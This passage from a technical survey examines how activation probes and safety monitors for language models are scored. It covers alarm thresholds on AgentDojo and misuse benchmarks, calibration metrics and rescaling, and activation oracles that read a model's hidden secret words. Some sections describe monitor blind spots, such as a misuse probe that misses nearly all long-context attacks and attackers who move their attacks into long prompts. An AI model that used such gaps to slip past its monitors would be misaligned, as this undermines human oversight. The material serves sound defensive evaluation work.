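The activations did improve detection in the first two settings. On high-stakes inputs, adding them to the text monitor raised AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.957, but it raised the TPR at the 5% limit from 38% to 64%. The 95% interval for that gain is 15 to 43 percentage points. AUROC can therefore understate an improvement as well as overstate an alarm's usefulness.

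Gao ran each AgentDojo test case ten times and counted alarms per case. A case with both safe and unsafe attempts counted once as a negative and once as a positive, so the 82 cases gave 75 negatives and 38 positives. The monitor that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 positives at the 5% limit.

These two results aren't directly comparable, because the AUROC measures how well single attempts are ranked, while the TPR is the share of positive cases caught. The sample is also so small that a monitor with a true TPR of up to about 9% could plausibly catch none of the 38 cases. Gao had set a minimum of 40 positive cases in advance and labels the test as having insufficient support. Still, even a TPR of 9% would be very low for an alarm, and you couldn't tell that from an AUROC of 0.92.

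The result also depends on grouping ten attempts. When Gao counted one attempt per case and set new thresholds, the joint monitor had an FPR of 11.8% and a TPR of 64.3% at the 10% limit. That analysis used only 34 negative and 14 positive cases. Repeating it with each of the ten attempts in turn gave TPRs from 0% to 96%. The ten-attempt figures apply to a system that retries tasks, so a developer whose agent runs each task once would need a new threshold and a new test.

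### Three reasons the alarms failed

ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 independent negative task templates, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% limit on the false positive rate (FPR) or the 59 needed for a 5% limit, so Gao set no threshold. A monitor without a threshold raises no alarms, so its FPR is zero, which could look like success in a results table. Recording more steps of the same tasks would not have helped, because it would have added no independent templates. The test runs produced 2,237 scored steps but only 28 negative templates.

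On refusals, the main problem was that positive and negative scores overlapped. There were plenty of negatives, and Gao removed the safety margin to see how much it lowered the TPR. With a threshold aimed at an FPR of exactly 5%, the activation probe still caught only 74.8% of refusals. At 10%, removing the margin raised the TPR from 77.8% to 81.3%, but the FPR reached 11.4%. The margin explains part of the shortfall at 10%, but at 5% even a perfectly placed threshold would probably miss the 80% target. Some test requests had also appeared in the training data, but the joint monitor's TPR was still only 71% and 77% on the 762 requests that had not.

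Gao also attributes the misses on high-stakes inputs to overlap, but the small number of negatives may have contributed. With 69 negatives, the developer could guarantee an FPR of at most 5% only by setting the threshold at the highest negative score, where the expected FPR is 1/70, or 1.4%. The FPR on the test set was 0.7%, far below the 5% limit. More negatives would have allowed a lower threshold, which might have raised the TPR.

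In AgentDojo, the data shifted between setting the threshold and testing it. The 10% threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 negative scores, so the expected FPR was about 5%, or roughly four false alarms in 75 cases. The last-token probe raised 14, and the joint monitor raised 15. If both sets came from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would be 0.17%. The two sets contained different user tasks, which may explain the shift. More negatives from the original tasks would have made the FPR estimate more precise for those tasks, but would not have corrected for the shift.

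False alarms can also be concentrated in one kind of task. At the 5% limit, the AgentDojo text monitor raised two false alarms, both in tasks involving the messaging app Slack. Its FPR was 14.3% on Slack tasks and 2.7% overall. The 14.3% is uncertain because there were so few cases, but keeping the overall FPR under a limit does not ensure that it stays under that limit for each group of users.

Gao's audit shows that a monitor with a high AUROC can still be a poor alarm, but not how often this happens. The four settings were not a random sample, and Gao had already seen earlier benchmark results for the first two. The agents all used the same 7-billion-parameter model. No monitor passed, so the audit also didn't test whether the procedure would pass a good alarm.

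### When AUROC falls and detection improves

If a probe will only be used at a low FPR, a developer can train it for that range. Gao trained a refusal probe to maximise partial AUROC up to an FPR of 10%. Full AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit the TPR rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Selecting by full AUROC would therefore have favoured the original probe, which caught fewer refusals and raised more false alarms at that limit.

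Gao ran this exploratory experiment after looking at the test results. A separate version aimed at the 5% limit had a TPR of 57.4%, compared with 71.9% for the original. The experiment shows that AUROC and detection can move in opposite directions, but it is weak evidence that training on partial AUROC usually helps.

### The weighted error behind Gemini's misuse probes

A fixed FPR limit doesn't specify how many missed attacks a probe must prevent to justify one more false alarm. Kramár and colleagues set this trade-off with the weights given in the first section: 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. They also tried fixed FPR limits but found them confusing, because the measure jumped when a probe crossed a limit.

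Their test data included two sets of ordinary traffic, five sets of attacks and two sets of harmless security questions. The published test errors match this formula:

weighted error = (50 × F + 5 × M + 2 × H) / 57

F is the average FPR on ordinary traffic, M the average share of attacks missed, and H the average FPR on security questions. For the linear probe with mean pooling, F is 0.775%, M is 58.84% and H is 9.81%, which gives 6.18%. The printed equation could also be read as weighting each dataset separately, but that would give about 12.3%.

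The table shows some of the errors behind the totals. The sliding-window probe is the one that the researchers selected for further experiments.

| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Long-context attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 2.04% |
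| Attention probe with sliding window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 3.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 10.6% | 3.71% |
| Linear probe, mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, maximum of moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 8.63% |

The mean linear probe missed 99.1% of long-context attacks, but its weighted error was only 6.18% because each of the five attack sets contributes 1/57 of the total. Missing every long-context attack therefore adds 1.75 percentage points, the same as flagging an extra 4% of prompts in one of the two ordinary sets. If the probe had caught every long-context attack, its weighted error would still have been 4.4%.

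The ranking also depends on the weights. The attention probe without a sliding window missed 88% of long-context attacks and still scored better than Flash Lite, which missed 55%. An earlier version of the work gave missed attacks a weight of 1. With the threshold chosen under those weights, the mean linear probe missed every long-context attack and 93% of multi-turn attacks, yet its weighted error was 1.63%, lower than Flash Lite's 1.78%. Kramár and colleagues raised the weight to 5 because the original one led to very high miss rates.

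The weights of 50 for false alarms and 5 for missed attacks apply to rates, so whether they are sensible depends on how common attacks are in real traffic. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, raising the miss rate by one percentage point adds one missed attack per 100,000 prompts, while raising the FPR by the same amount adds 999 false alarms. The penalty for the FPR increase is ten times as large but is spread over 999 false alarms, so one missed attack counts about 100 times as much as one false alarm. The two would count equally if one prompt in 11 were an attack.

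Averaging across attack types also assumes that attackers won't adapt. A user who learns that long prompts get past the probe can put every attack in a long prompt, and the miss rate for that user's attacks is then 99.1%. For a defence against misuse, the worst row of the error table matters at least as much as the weighted total.

The moving-average probe has the opposite problem, with far more false alarms on long prompts than on short ones. Kramár and colleagues chose the thresholds on short prompts, so this is another shift between threshold-setting and test data. Ranking this probe last may well be justified if attacks are rare, since a 13.6% FPR would give reviewers too many false alarms from people working on large codebases. The weighted error doesn't show that the two linear probes fail in opposite ways, or that one might work on short prompts only.

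### Moving a probe to another model

A developer who replaces a language model may want to keep the old probe instead of collecting new labels. But activations from different models aren't directly comparable, and can even have different lengths. To make them comparable, Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, run the same few hundred reference texts through each model and describe a new text by the angles between its activations and those of each reference text. This gives a list of the same length for every model, so a probe trained on one model's lists can be applied to another's.

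The probes kept most of their AUROC when moved to a new model. When they judged whether a model's replies were unsafe, AUROC fell from 0.949 to 0.864 on one set of prompts and from 0.875 to 0.836 on another. These figures are averages over six models, each used in turn as the new one, with the source probe chosen by how well it worked on the other models. Bakker and Louizos report that the probes kept 85% of their above-chance AUROC on this task and 88% on predicting whether a maths solution would be correct.

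Recall (TPR) at 10% FPR fell more. Bakker and Louizos single out the safety task and a two-option version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One TruthfulQA probe predicted which option the model would choose. After the move, its AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.983, but the share of positives it missed at 10% FPR rose from 0.2% to 4.6%.

A harder task was to predict which option was correct. The transferred probes had an AUROC of 0.731, compared with 0.891 for probes trained and tested on the same model. At 10% FPR, the transferred probes detected only 34% of positives, while random scores would detect 10%. Choosing the source probe by AUROC slightly raised average AUROC, from 0.725 to 0.731, but lowered recall at that FPR from 37.4% to 34.0%. These differences are small and come from three runs, but AUROC and recall again moved in opposite directions.

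These averages also hide the fact that every probe transferred to Llama-3.2-3B performed close to chance on this task, although a probe trained on that model worked well. The trivia results are weak evidence of how well probes work as alarms, because the "positive" class was the set of questions whose answer was option B.

Computing recall at 10% FPR for a probe moved to a new model requires labels from that model to set the threshold. But moving a probe is attractive because it needs no such labels, so in practice the developer might keep the old threshold as well. If scores run higher on the new model, the FPR could then be far above 10% even if the ranking is unchanged. A test of the transferred probe would therefore have to keep the old threshold fixed and report the resulting FPR on the new model.

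## How is calibration measured, and how well calibrated are probes?

A probe can rank answers as well on new data as it did before but give them all higher scores. This shift makes the old threshold unreliable and the scores wrong as probabilities. A probe is calibrated if, at every score, the share of correct answers is close to that score. For example, about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct.

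### Two probes and 100 answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right, and two new probes estimate the chance that each answer is correct. Probe A gives every answer 0.7. Probe B gives 0.9 to 50 answers, 48 of them correct, and 0.5 to the other 50, 22 of them correct.

A reliability diagram plots the share of correct answers against the stated probability, so a calibrated probe's points lie on the diagonal. Probe A has one point, which is on the diagonal. Probe B has one point slightly above it (0.9 stated, 0.96 correct), where the probe is underconfident, and one slightly below it (0.5 stated, 0.44 correct), where it is overconfident.

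Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number. It sorts the answers into bins by score, often ten bins of width 0.1, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_k / N) × |accuracy_k − average score_k|

Here n_k is the number of answers in bin k and N is the total. Probe A's ECE is 0, and Probe B's is 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.06. ECE therefore ranks A above B, although A's scores don't help distinguish which answers to trust. A developer who only wants answers with at least an 80% chance of being right would accept no answers using A and 50 using B, two of which are wrong.

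The Brier score, the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome (here 1 for correct and 0 for wrong), favours Probe B:

- Probe A: (70 × 0.3² + 30 × 0.7²) / 100 = 0.21
- Probe B: (48 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.9² + 50 × 0.5²) / 100 = 0.146

A probe's expected Brier score gets worse if its stated probability is too high or too low. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the probe outputs q, the expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The second term is zero only when q = p, so the expected penalty is lowest there. Statisticians call a score with this property a strictly proper scoring rule.

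Log loss, another measure, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to what happened, averaged over all answers. Probe A's log loss is 0.61 and Probe B's is 0.44. Log loss penalizes confident errors far more than the Brier score does. A wrong answer with a score of 0.99 adds a penalty of 4.6, against 0.98 for the Brier score, and a wrong answer with a score of exactly 1 makes the log loss infinite. Software usually avoids this by capping scores just below 1, so a log loss dominated by a few confident errors can depend on where the cap is.

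The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed accuracy, so a lower value is better, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. It is high when the probe separates answers likely to be right from those likely to be wrong. Uncertainty is the overall accuracy times the overall error rate, here 0.7 × 0.3, and doesn't depend on the probe.

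| | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.06 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.0036 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.0676 |
| Uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.146 |
| Log loss | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.81 |

Probe B loses 0.0036 through imperfect calibration and gains 0.0676 by telling the answers apart. This split is exact when each bin contains only identical scores, but mixing different scores in a bin leaves a small remainder.

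The uncertainty term makes Brier scores hard to compare between datasets. A lie detector that gives every reply a score of 0.04, in traffic where 4% of replies are lies, has a Brier score of 0.038. This is much better than Probe B's 0.146, even though the detector can't distinguish lies from honest replies. It helps to compare a probe's Brier score with the score from always guessing the base rate on the same data.

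Two probes can also have the same Brier score for opposite reasons. In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) give a hypothetical example in which half the problems are easy, with a 75% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 25% chance. A probe that scores every problem 0.5 and an overconfident probe that scores easy problems 1 and hard ones 0 both have a Brier score of 0.25. The constant probe has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5, while the overconfident one has an ECE of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.75. Changing the overconfident probe's scores to 0.75 and 0.25 would lower its Brier score to 0.188, but rescaling can't lower the constant probe's.

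### How bins and sample size change ECE

Probe B's ECE of 0.06 depends on the bins. If there are two bins split at 0.5, and scores of exactly 0.5 go in the upper one, all 100 answers fall in that bin. Their average score is 0.7 and their accuracy is 70%, so the ECE is 0. The overconfidence at 0.5 cancels the underconfidence at 0.9. Splitting a bin can raise the ECE but never lower it, because errors that cancelled inside the bin then count separately.

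More bins also mean fewer answers in each, so more of the gap in each bin is due to chance. ECE counts every gap as positive, so chance gaps add up instead of cancelling out. A perfectly calibrated probe whose scores are spread evenly over ten bins will have an average ECE of about 0.10 on 100 answers and about 0.01 on 10,000. A probe that gives every answer 0.7, when 70% of answers are correct, uses only one bin and will average about 0.04 on 100 answers. The less informative probe therefore tends to get a lower ECE on small test sets.

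A debiased estimator subtracts the part of the gap that chance would be expected to produce. For squared gaps, the corrected value for a bin of n answers is

(accuracy − average score)² − accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / (n − 1)

For Probe B, this reduces the average squared gap from 0.0036 to about 0.0007. Most of its apparent miscalibration may be noise, because 50 answers are too few to distinguish 96% accuracy from 90% with much confidence. The corrected value can be negative for a single bin, which is necessary for the average to be correct. For ordinary ECE, a researcher can instead simulate outcomes from the stated probabilities to estimate the ECE a perfectly calibrated probe would get on a test set of the same size.

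Smooth ECE measures calibration without bins. It estimates the accuracy at each score from a weighted average over answers with similar scores, and it sets the width of that range automatically. Nobody has to choose the number of bins, and a tiny change in a score can't move an answer from one bin to another. A probe with a smooth ECE of zero isn't necessarily useful, since a probe that always predicts the base rate also achieves zero.

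### Rescaling the scores

A developer can often fix a miscalibrated probe without retraining it by fitting a function that maps each score to a better-calibrated probability. The common methods apply this function to the score itself or to its log-odds, L = ln(score / (1 − score)).

- Temperature scaling divides L by a single number T. With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5.
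- Platt scaling replaces L with aL + b, where a and b come from an ordinary logistic regression of the outcomes on L.
- Isotonic regression fits whatever non-decreasing function matches the outcomes best, which produces a staircase.

On Probe B's 100 answers, Platt scaling with a = 1.56 and b = −0.24 changes a score of 0.9 to 0.96 and a score of 0.5 to 0.44, and isotonic regression would do the same. Temperature scaling can't make both changes, because it always leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged. It can correct a probe whose scores are all too extreme or too close to 0.5, but not one whose scores are all too high.

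Each method needs labelled examples that the probe wasn't trained on, drawn from the same kind of data the probe will be used on. Temperature scaling estimates only one number, so it needs the fewest examples. Isotonic regression needs the most because it can add a step to fit a chance cluster of right or wrong answers.

Platt scaling with a positive slope and temperature scaling are strictly increasing functions, so they can improve calibration while preserving the order of the scores. AUROC depends only on that order, so it doesn't change. The TPR at a fixed FPR also stays the same if the developer moves the threshold along with the scores. Isotonic regression can give the same value to answers that had different scores, and since AUROC counts a tie as half, it may change slightly.

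### Estimating whether a judge's verdict is right

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained linear probes to estimate how likely a language model is to be correct when it judges which of two responses is better. The model reasons about the responses, describes its uncertainty in words and then gives a verdict. The probe reads the residual stream at the last token and is trained with the Brier score as its loss. The researchers also tried binary cross-entropy and focal loss, and report that the Brier loss at a middle layer gave the best calibration.

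The probes were trained on the Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which contain about 12,700 response pairs with a verifiable right answer and 10,200 pairs with human preferences. They were tested on held-out PPE data and on two benchmarks not used in training: JudgeBench, with 620 difficult pairs, and RewardBench, with about 3,000 mostly easier ones. The table gives the range of ECEs across six judges with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The alternatives to the probes are the confidence the judge writes down and the share of ten sampled verdicts that agree with the majority.

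| Test data | Probe | Written confidence | Agreement of ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, verifiable answers | 0.018–0.075 | 0.074–0.213 | 0.109–0.261 |
| PPE, human preferences | 0.039–0.093 | 0.120–0.195 | 0.065–0.310 |
| JudgeBench | 0.048–0.135 | 0.107–0.263 | 0.105–0.259 |
| RewardBench | 0.067–0.190 | 0.007–0.078 | 0.031–0.249 |

The probes did well on data like their training data and on JudgeBench, using about a tenth of the compute that ten samples require. On RewardBench, however, written confidence was better calibrated than the probes for all six judges. The difference between benchmarks was most striking for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned as a judge, whose written confidence had an ECE of 0.263 on JudgeBench and 0.007 on RewardBench. Radharapu and colleagues explain that judges tend to overstate their confidence, but high confidence happens to be accurate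 on an easy benchmark, where they are nearly always right.

The probes were underconfident on RewardBench. Radharapu and colleagues suggest that this could be an advantage in fields such as medicine, where trusting a wrong verdict can do serious harm. But the probes may be underconfident only because their training data were harder than the test. If so, they could be overconfident on data harder than the training data.

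The probes could also be well calibrated without being able to pick out wrong verdicts. On JudgeBench, their AUROCs ranged from 0.52 to 0.71 across seven judges. For Llama 70B, the probe's ECE was 0.077, about half the 0.145 of the judge's written confidence, but their AUROCs were nearly identical (0.581 and 0.580). The probe would therefore help a developer estimate what share of this judge's verdicts to trust, but it would be almost no better than the written confidence for choosing which verdicts to send to a reviewer.

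### Activation oracles, where ECE and AUROC disagree

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in plain language about another model's activations. A researcher runs a text through the target model and records the activations at a chosen layer. The researcher then rescales these activations and adds them to the oracle's own activations at placeholder tokens in its prompt. The oracle then answers a question such as "What is the secret word in this text?"

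An activation oracle's answer doesn't include a confidence estimate. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, compared five ways to add one. Their target models had been fine-tuned to give hints about one of 20 secret words but never to write it, so each of the oracle's answers is clearly right or wrong. They tested each method on four oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters, using 6,000 cases per oracle (20 words × 100 prompts to the target × 3 questions to the oracle).

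Three of the methods need no list of possible answers and no change to the question: the probability the oracle assigns to its answer, the share of 20 sampled answers that agree, and a number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes down. Another method has the oracle rate its confidence with one of five labels and uses the probability it assigns to "very high". The last method scores all 20 candidate words directly and picks the most probable. The metrics diverge in the results for the two Gemma oracles.

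| Confidence method | Gemma-3-27B: ECE | Brier | AUROC | Gemma-2-9B: ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.151 | 0.161 | 0.905 | 0.037 | 0.162 | 0.666 |
| Agreement of 20 samples | 0.134 | 0.153 | 0.887 | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.724 |
| Written number | 0.562 | 0.559 | 0.531 | 0.783 | 0.783 | 0.500 |
| "Very high" label | 0.088 | 0.183 | 0.813 | 0.181 | 0.198 | 0.635 |
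| Scoring 20 candidates | 0.131 | 0.095 | 0.959 | 0.090 | 0.115 | 0.922 |

On Gemma-3-27B, the "very high" label has the lowest ECE, but the answer probability has a better AUROC and Brier score. Both methods had the same accuracy (43.3%), so the differences come from the confidence scores, not the answers. An auditor who chose by ECE would pick the method that is worse at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

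On Gemma-2-9B, the answer probability has a low ECE of 0.037. The oracle was right 21.7% of the time, and a constant confidence of 0.217 would have had a Brier score of 0.170, only slightly worse than the answer probability's 0.162. The low ECE therefore comes mostly from staying close to the oracle's average accuracy. Scoring the 20 candidates has a higher ECE but separates right from wrong answers far better. It also raised accuracy to 59%, mainly because the oracle could no longer answer with a generic word such as "secret" or "password". However, this method requires a list of candidates, which an auditor who doesn't know what a model might be hiding doesn't have.

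The agreement of 20 samples on Gemma-2-9B has the reverse problem. It ranks answers better than the answer probability does, but its Brier score of 0.183 is worse than that of the constant guess, because the samples agree too often. Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 1.5, which makes the samples more random, lowered the ECE from 0.177 to 0.054 and the Brier score to 0.145. This temperature is different from the one used in the rescaling method. Labels for five secret words were enough to choose a good value.

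The confidence score that each oracle wrote was useless. Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time, so its ECE was its error rate, 78.3%. Qwen3.6-27B's scores had an AUROC of 0.404, so it tended to write higher numbers when it was wrong than when it was right.

Torrielli and colleagues also tested rescaling by fitting Platt scaling to a random half of the cases for Qwen3-8B and testing it on the other half. The written number's ECE fell from 0.579 to 0.009. But its AUROC was 0.516, barely above chance, so the rescaled confidence could do little more than repeat the oracle's average accuracy. Reporting only the ECE after rescaling can therefore make almost any score look good.

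A random split also puts every secret word in both halves. A harder test fits the rescaling on ten words and applies it to the other ten:

| ECE on Qwen3-8B, tested on new words | No rescaling | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.172 | 0.180 | 0.128 | 0.127 |
| Agreement of 20 samples | 0.061 | 0.033 | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| Written number | 0.691 | 0.354 | 0.219 | 0.217 |

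Platt scaling made the agreement method worse on new words, while temperature scaling improved it. Some words are much harder for the oracle than others, and Platt scaling's extra parameter lets it fit the average difficulty of the ten words it saw. These results come from only one random division of 20 words, so the exact figures mean little. But a developer should test a rescaling on new kinds of content, which a random split doesn't do.

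### Scoring the decisions

If the purpose of a confidence score is to decide whether to act, another option is to measure how good the decisions are. Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *MICE for CATs*, did this for language models that call software tools, where a wrong call might delete a user's files. A correct call earns 1, making no call earns 0, and a wrong call costs c. Acting pays off on average when the chance of being right is above

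threshold = c / (1 + c)

so a wrong call that costs 9 requires more than 90% confidence. The metric, expected tool-calling utility, is the average earned per case when the system follows this rule. For the two imaginary probes, it comes out as follows:

| Cost of a wrong call | Threshold | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 |
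| 9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

When the penalty for an error is low, the best policy is to act every time, so a better probe adds nothing. At a penalty of 4, Probe B is worth 0.40 per case and Probe A nothing. In the last row, Probe B's top 50 answers are 96% correct and acting on them would earn 0.30 per case, but miscalibration prevents this because their score of 0.9 doesn't exceed the threshold. A small calibration error near the threshold can matter more than a large one elsewhere, and ECE doesn't take this into account.

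MICE estimates whether a model's tool call is correct. It decodes a rough version of the call from each intermediate layer and measures how similar each version is to the final call. A small classifier then combines these similarities with the probability that the model gave to the call. The researchers trained the classifier on 1,500 examples and tested it on 750, using three Llama models.

The baselines rescaled the model's own probability. On Llama-3.2-3B, rescaling with a smoothing kernel gave a smooth ECE of 0.027, which was better than the 0.041 for MICE with a random forest. But MICE had a higher utility averaged over all thresholds, at 0.095 compared with 0.057 for the baseline. The unscaled probability had an average utility of −0.458, so a system that used it would have done worse than one that never called a tool.

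*The ACUTE Protocol*, by Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), generalises the idea to any output that a user can trust or reject. Its metric, EURO, divides the value of a probe's decisions by the value that perfect decisions would have had. At threshold u,

EURO(u) = [(1 − u) × correct answers trusted + u × wrong answers rejected] / [(1 − u) × all correct answers + u × all wrong answers]

At a threshold of 0.8, Probe A rejects everything and gets (0.8 × 30) / (0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 30) = 0.63. Probe B trusts 48 correct answers and rejects 28 wrong ones, which gives 0.84. Rejecting everything scores 0 under the tool-calling metric, but EURO gives credit for each wrong answer rejected, so a probe with a EURO of 0.63 may be one that never trusts an answer.

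The ACUTE researchers average EURO over all thresholds from 0 to 1 so that they can compare probes without fixing a threshold. They present this as an improvement on ECE, using the example of a model that is right half the time. A probe that gives every correct answer a confidence of 0.75 and every wrong one 0.25 has an ECE of 0.25. A probe that always gives 0.5 has a perfect ECE of 0, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Averaged EURO ranks the first probe higher, at 0.94 versus 0.75.

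The Brier score already does this, with values of 0.0625 and 0.25. When half the answers are correct, averaged EURO is exactly one minus the Brier score. A wrong answer with score p causes a loss of u at every threshold u below p, which adds up to p²/2. A correct answer causes a loss of 1 − u at every threshold above its score, which adds up to (1 − p)²/2. The average loss is therefore half the Brier score. At other accuracies, the formula weights the thresholds differently. Utility metrics are most informative when a developer knows roughly how much loss an error causes and reports the value at the corresponding threshold.

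The ACUTE estimators are classifiers that read a model's activations averaged over its output. Average results across six language models again show that the better-calibrated estimator is not always the more useful one. On a tool-calling benchmark, rescaling the model's own probability with a histogram gave a smooth ECE of 0.02 and an averaged EURO of 0.78. A classifier that read 20 summary features of the activations had a worse smooth ECE (0.06) but a better EURO (0.88). On multiple-choice questions, using activations from a late layer raised EURO from 0.79 to 0.83 over the best rescaled probability, with the same smooth ECE of 0.07. For summaries of scientific papers, using activations raised EURO only from 0.77 to 0.78.

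### What happens when the data change

Unlike AUROC, calibration depends on the base rate. Suppose a developer calibrates a lie detector on a dataset in which half the replies are lies, then uses it on traffic in which 4% are lies. If lies and honest replies each keep the same distribution of scores, AUROC stays the same. But the overall odds of a lie fall from 1:1 to 1:24, so the odds at any given score also shrink by a factor of 24. A score of 0.9 used to mean odds of 9:1 and now means 9:24, or a 27% chance of a lie.

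Changing the language of a prompt can shift the base rate just as sharply. Paganelli and colleagues translated 3,000 maths problems from English into nine other languages and trained probes to predict, before a model began its answer, how likely it was to be right. They sampled five answers to each problem to estimate the true success rate. Qwen3-4B solved 71.6% of the English test problems and 14.5% of the Swahili ones. The table shows how well different probes predicted its success, averaged over the nine non-English languages.

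| Training data for the probe | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 0.729 | 0.125 | 0.213 |
| English only, then Platt scaling on several languages | 0.729 | 0.099 | 0.208 |
| Ten languages, same total number of problems | 0.741 | 0.043 | 0.190 |
| The test language itself | 0.758 | 0.031 | 0.183 |

The English probe's AUROC was only 0.029 lower than that of probes trained on each test language, but its ECE was four times as high. The pattern was similar for the other seven model configurations. Across all eight, the average ECE was 0.095 for English probes and 0.032 for probes trained on the test language. With 450 test problems per language, sampling noise probably accounts for part of the 0.032.

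Platt scaling helped only a little, even though the researchers fitted it on data that included the test languages. The same curve maps a score of 0.7 to the same probability in every language, but the right probability differs between French and Swahili. For one of the eight configurations (Qwen3.5-4B), rescaling a similar English-trained probe raised the ECE slightly, from 0.133 to 0.141. A separate curve for each language might work better but would need labels in each one. The researchers didn't test fitting the curve on English data alone, but this would be unlikely to help because the probe's training already minimised squared error on English problems.

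Paganelli and colleagues also measured how much the miscalibration harms routing. Their router estimates how likely each of eight model configurations is to solve a problem, then weighs that against the price. Because it compares scores from different probes, if one probe overestimates its configuration's chances, the router sends that configuration problems it can't solve. Rescaling a probe's scores doesn't change its AUROC, but it does change which configuration the router picks.

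At the settings chosen for the highest success rate, the English-trained router solved 80.8% of the problems, or 85.0% after rescaling. The router trained on ten languages solved 86.6% and cost 13% less than always using the strongest configuration, which solved 85.9%. The difference between those two success rates is too small to show which is better. Across all the price settings tested, rescaling closed about a quarter of the gap between the English and ten-language routers. The rest of the gap was due at least partly to better ranking, since training on ten languages also raised AUROC.

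Writing style has a similar effect. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, 2026) had a language model rewrite 500 medical exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, a clinician's shorthand and casual internet slang. They trained probes to tell right answers from wrong ones on the textbook versions of 400 questions, and tested them on the other 100. Averaged over four models, AUROC was 0.775 on textbook prose and about 0.68 on the other styles.

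| Average ECE | Before rescaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Patient | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
| Clinical note | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
| Casual | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |

The probes were badly calibrated even on textbook prose. A likely reason is that they had only 800 training examples but thousands of activation entries to fit. Under those conditions, logistic regression can separate the training set almost perfectly and push its scores towards 0 and 1. The judge probes, which had low ECEs on familiar data, were trained on thousands of examples.

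The scores also moved in different directions depending on the style. For Llama-3-8B, the threshold with the highest Youden's J was 0.64 on textbook prose, 0.97 on patient language, close to 1 on clinical notes and 0.04 on casual text. These values are noisy because the researchers chose them on the test data, but a threshold of 0.64 would clearly give very different results across styles.

Platt scaling cut the average ECE from 0.341 to 0.135. Mishra and colleagues point out that only one of 16 combinations of model and style then fell below 0.05, a common cut-off for good calibration. But they measured these ECEs on about 100 examples, and with so few, even a perfectly calibrated probe would usually have an ECE above 0.05 unless it gave nearly every example the same score. The ECEs after Platt scaling may therefore be partly noise, though those before it are far too large for chance to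 explain.

It is less clear whether a rescaling fitted on one style works on another, because the description of the experiment leaves open whether each style had its own rescaling or all four shared one fitted on textbook prose. A shared rescaling would help explain why isotonic regression worked almost as well as Platt scaling on textbook prose but much worse on the other styles. If the rescaling was shared, Platt scaling carried over in part, with nearly twice the error on the new styles as on textbook prose.

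For medical specialties, the study reports AUROC, which measures ranking, but not calibration. Probes trained on seven specialties lost about 0.03 in AUROC on eight others. Qwen3-4B's English probe lost about as much on other languages, and its ECE quadrupled there, so a hospital couldn't assume that the scores still work as probabilities in a new department.

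## How are heads that grade or rank answers scored?

A reward head's output isn't a probability and has no fixed zero, so neither calibration nor a single threshold suits it. Its training compares two responses to the same prompt, and its usual metric does the same. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher reward, with a tie counting as half. Suppose a head gives these rewards:

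| Prompt | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1.0 | −3.0 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

The head ranks two of the three pairs correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 67%. AUROC compares every preferred response with every rejected one, across prompts. The preferred response has the higher reward in five of those nine comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.56. Giving both responses to prompt 2 low rewards reduces the head's AUROC, but it doesn't harm the choice between those two responses.

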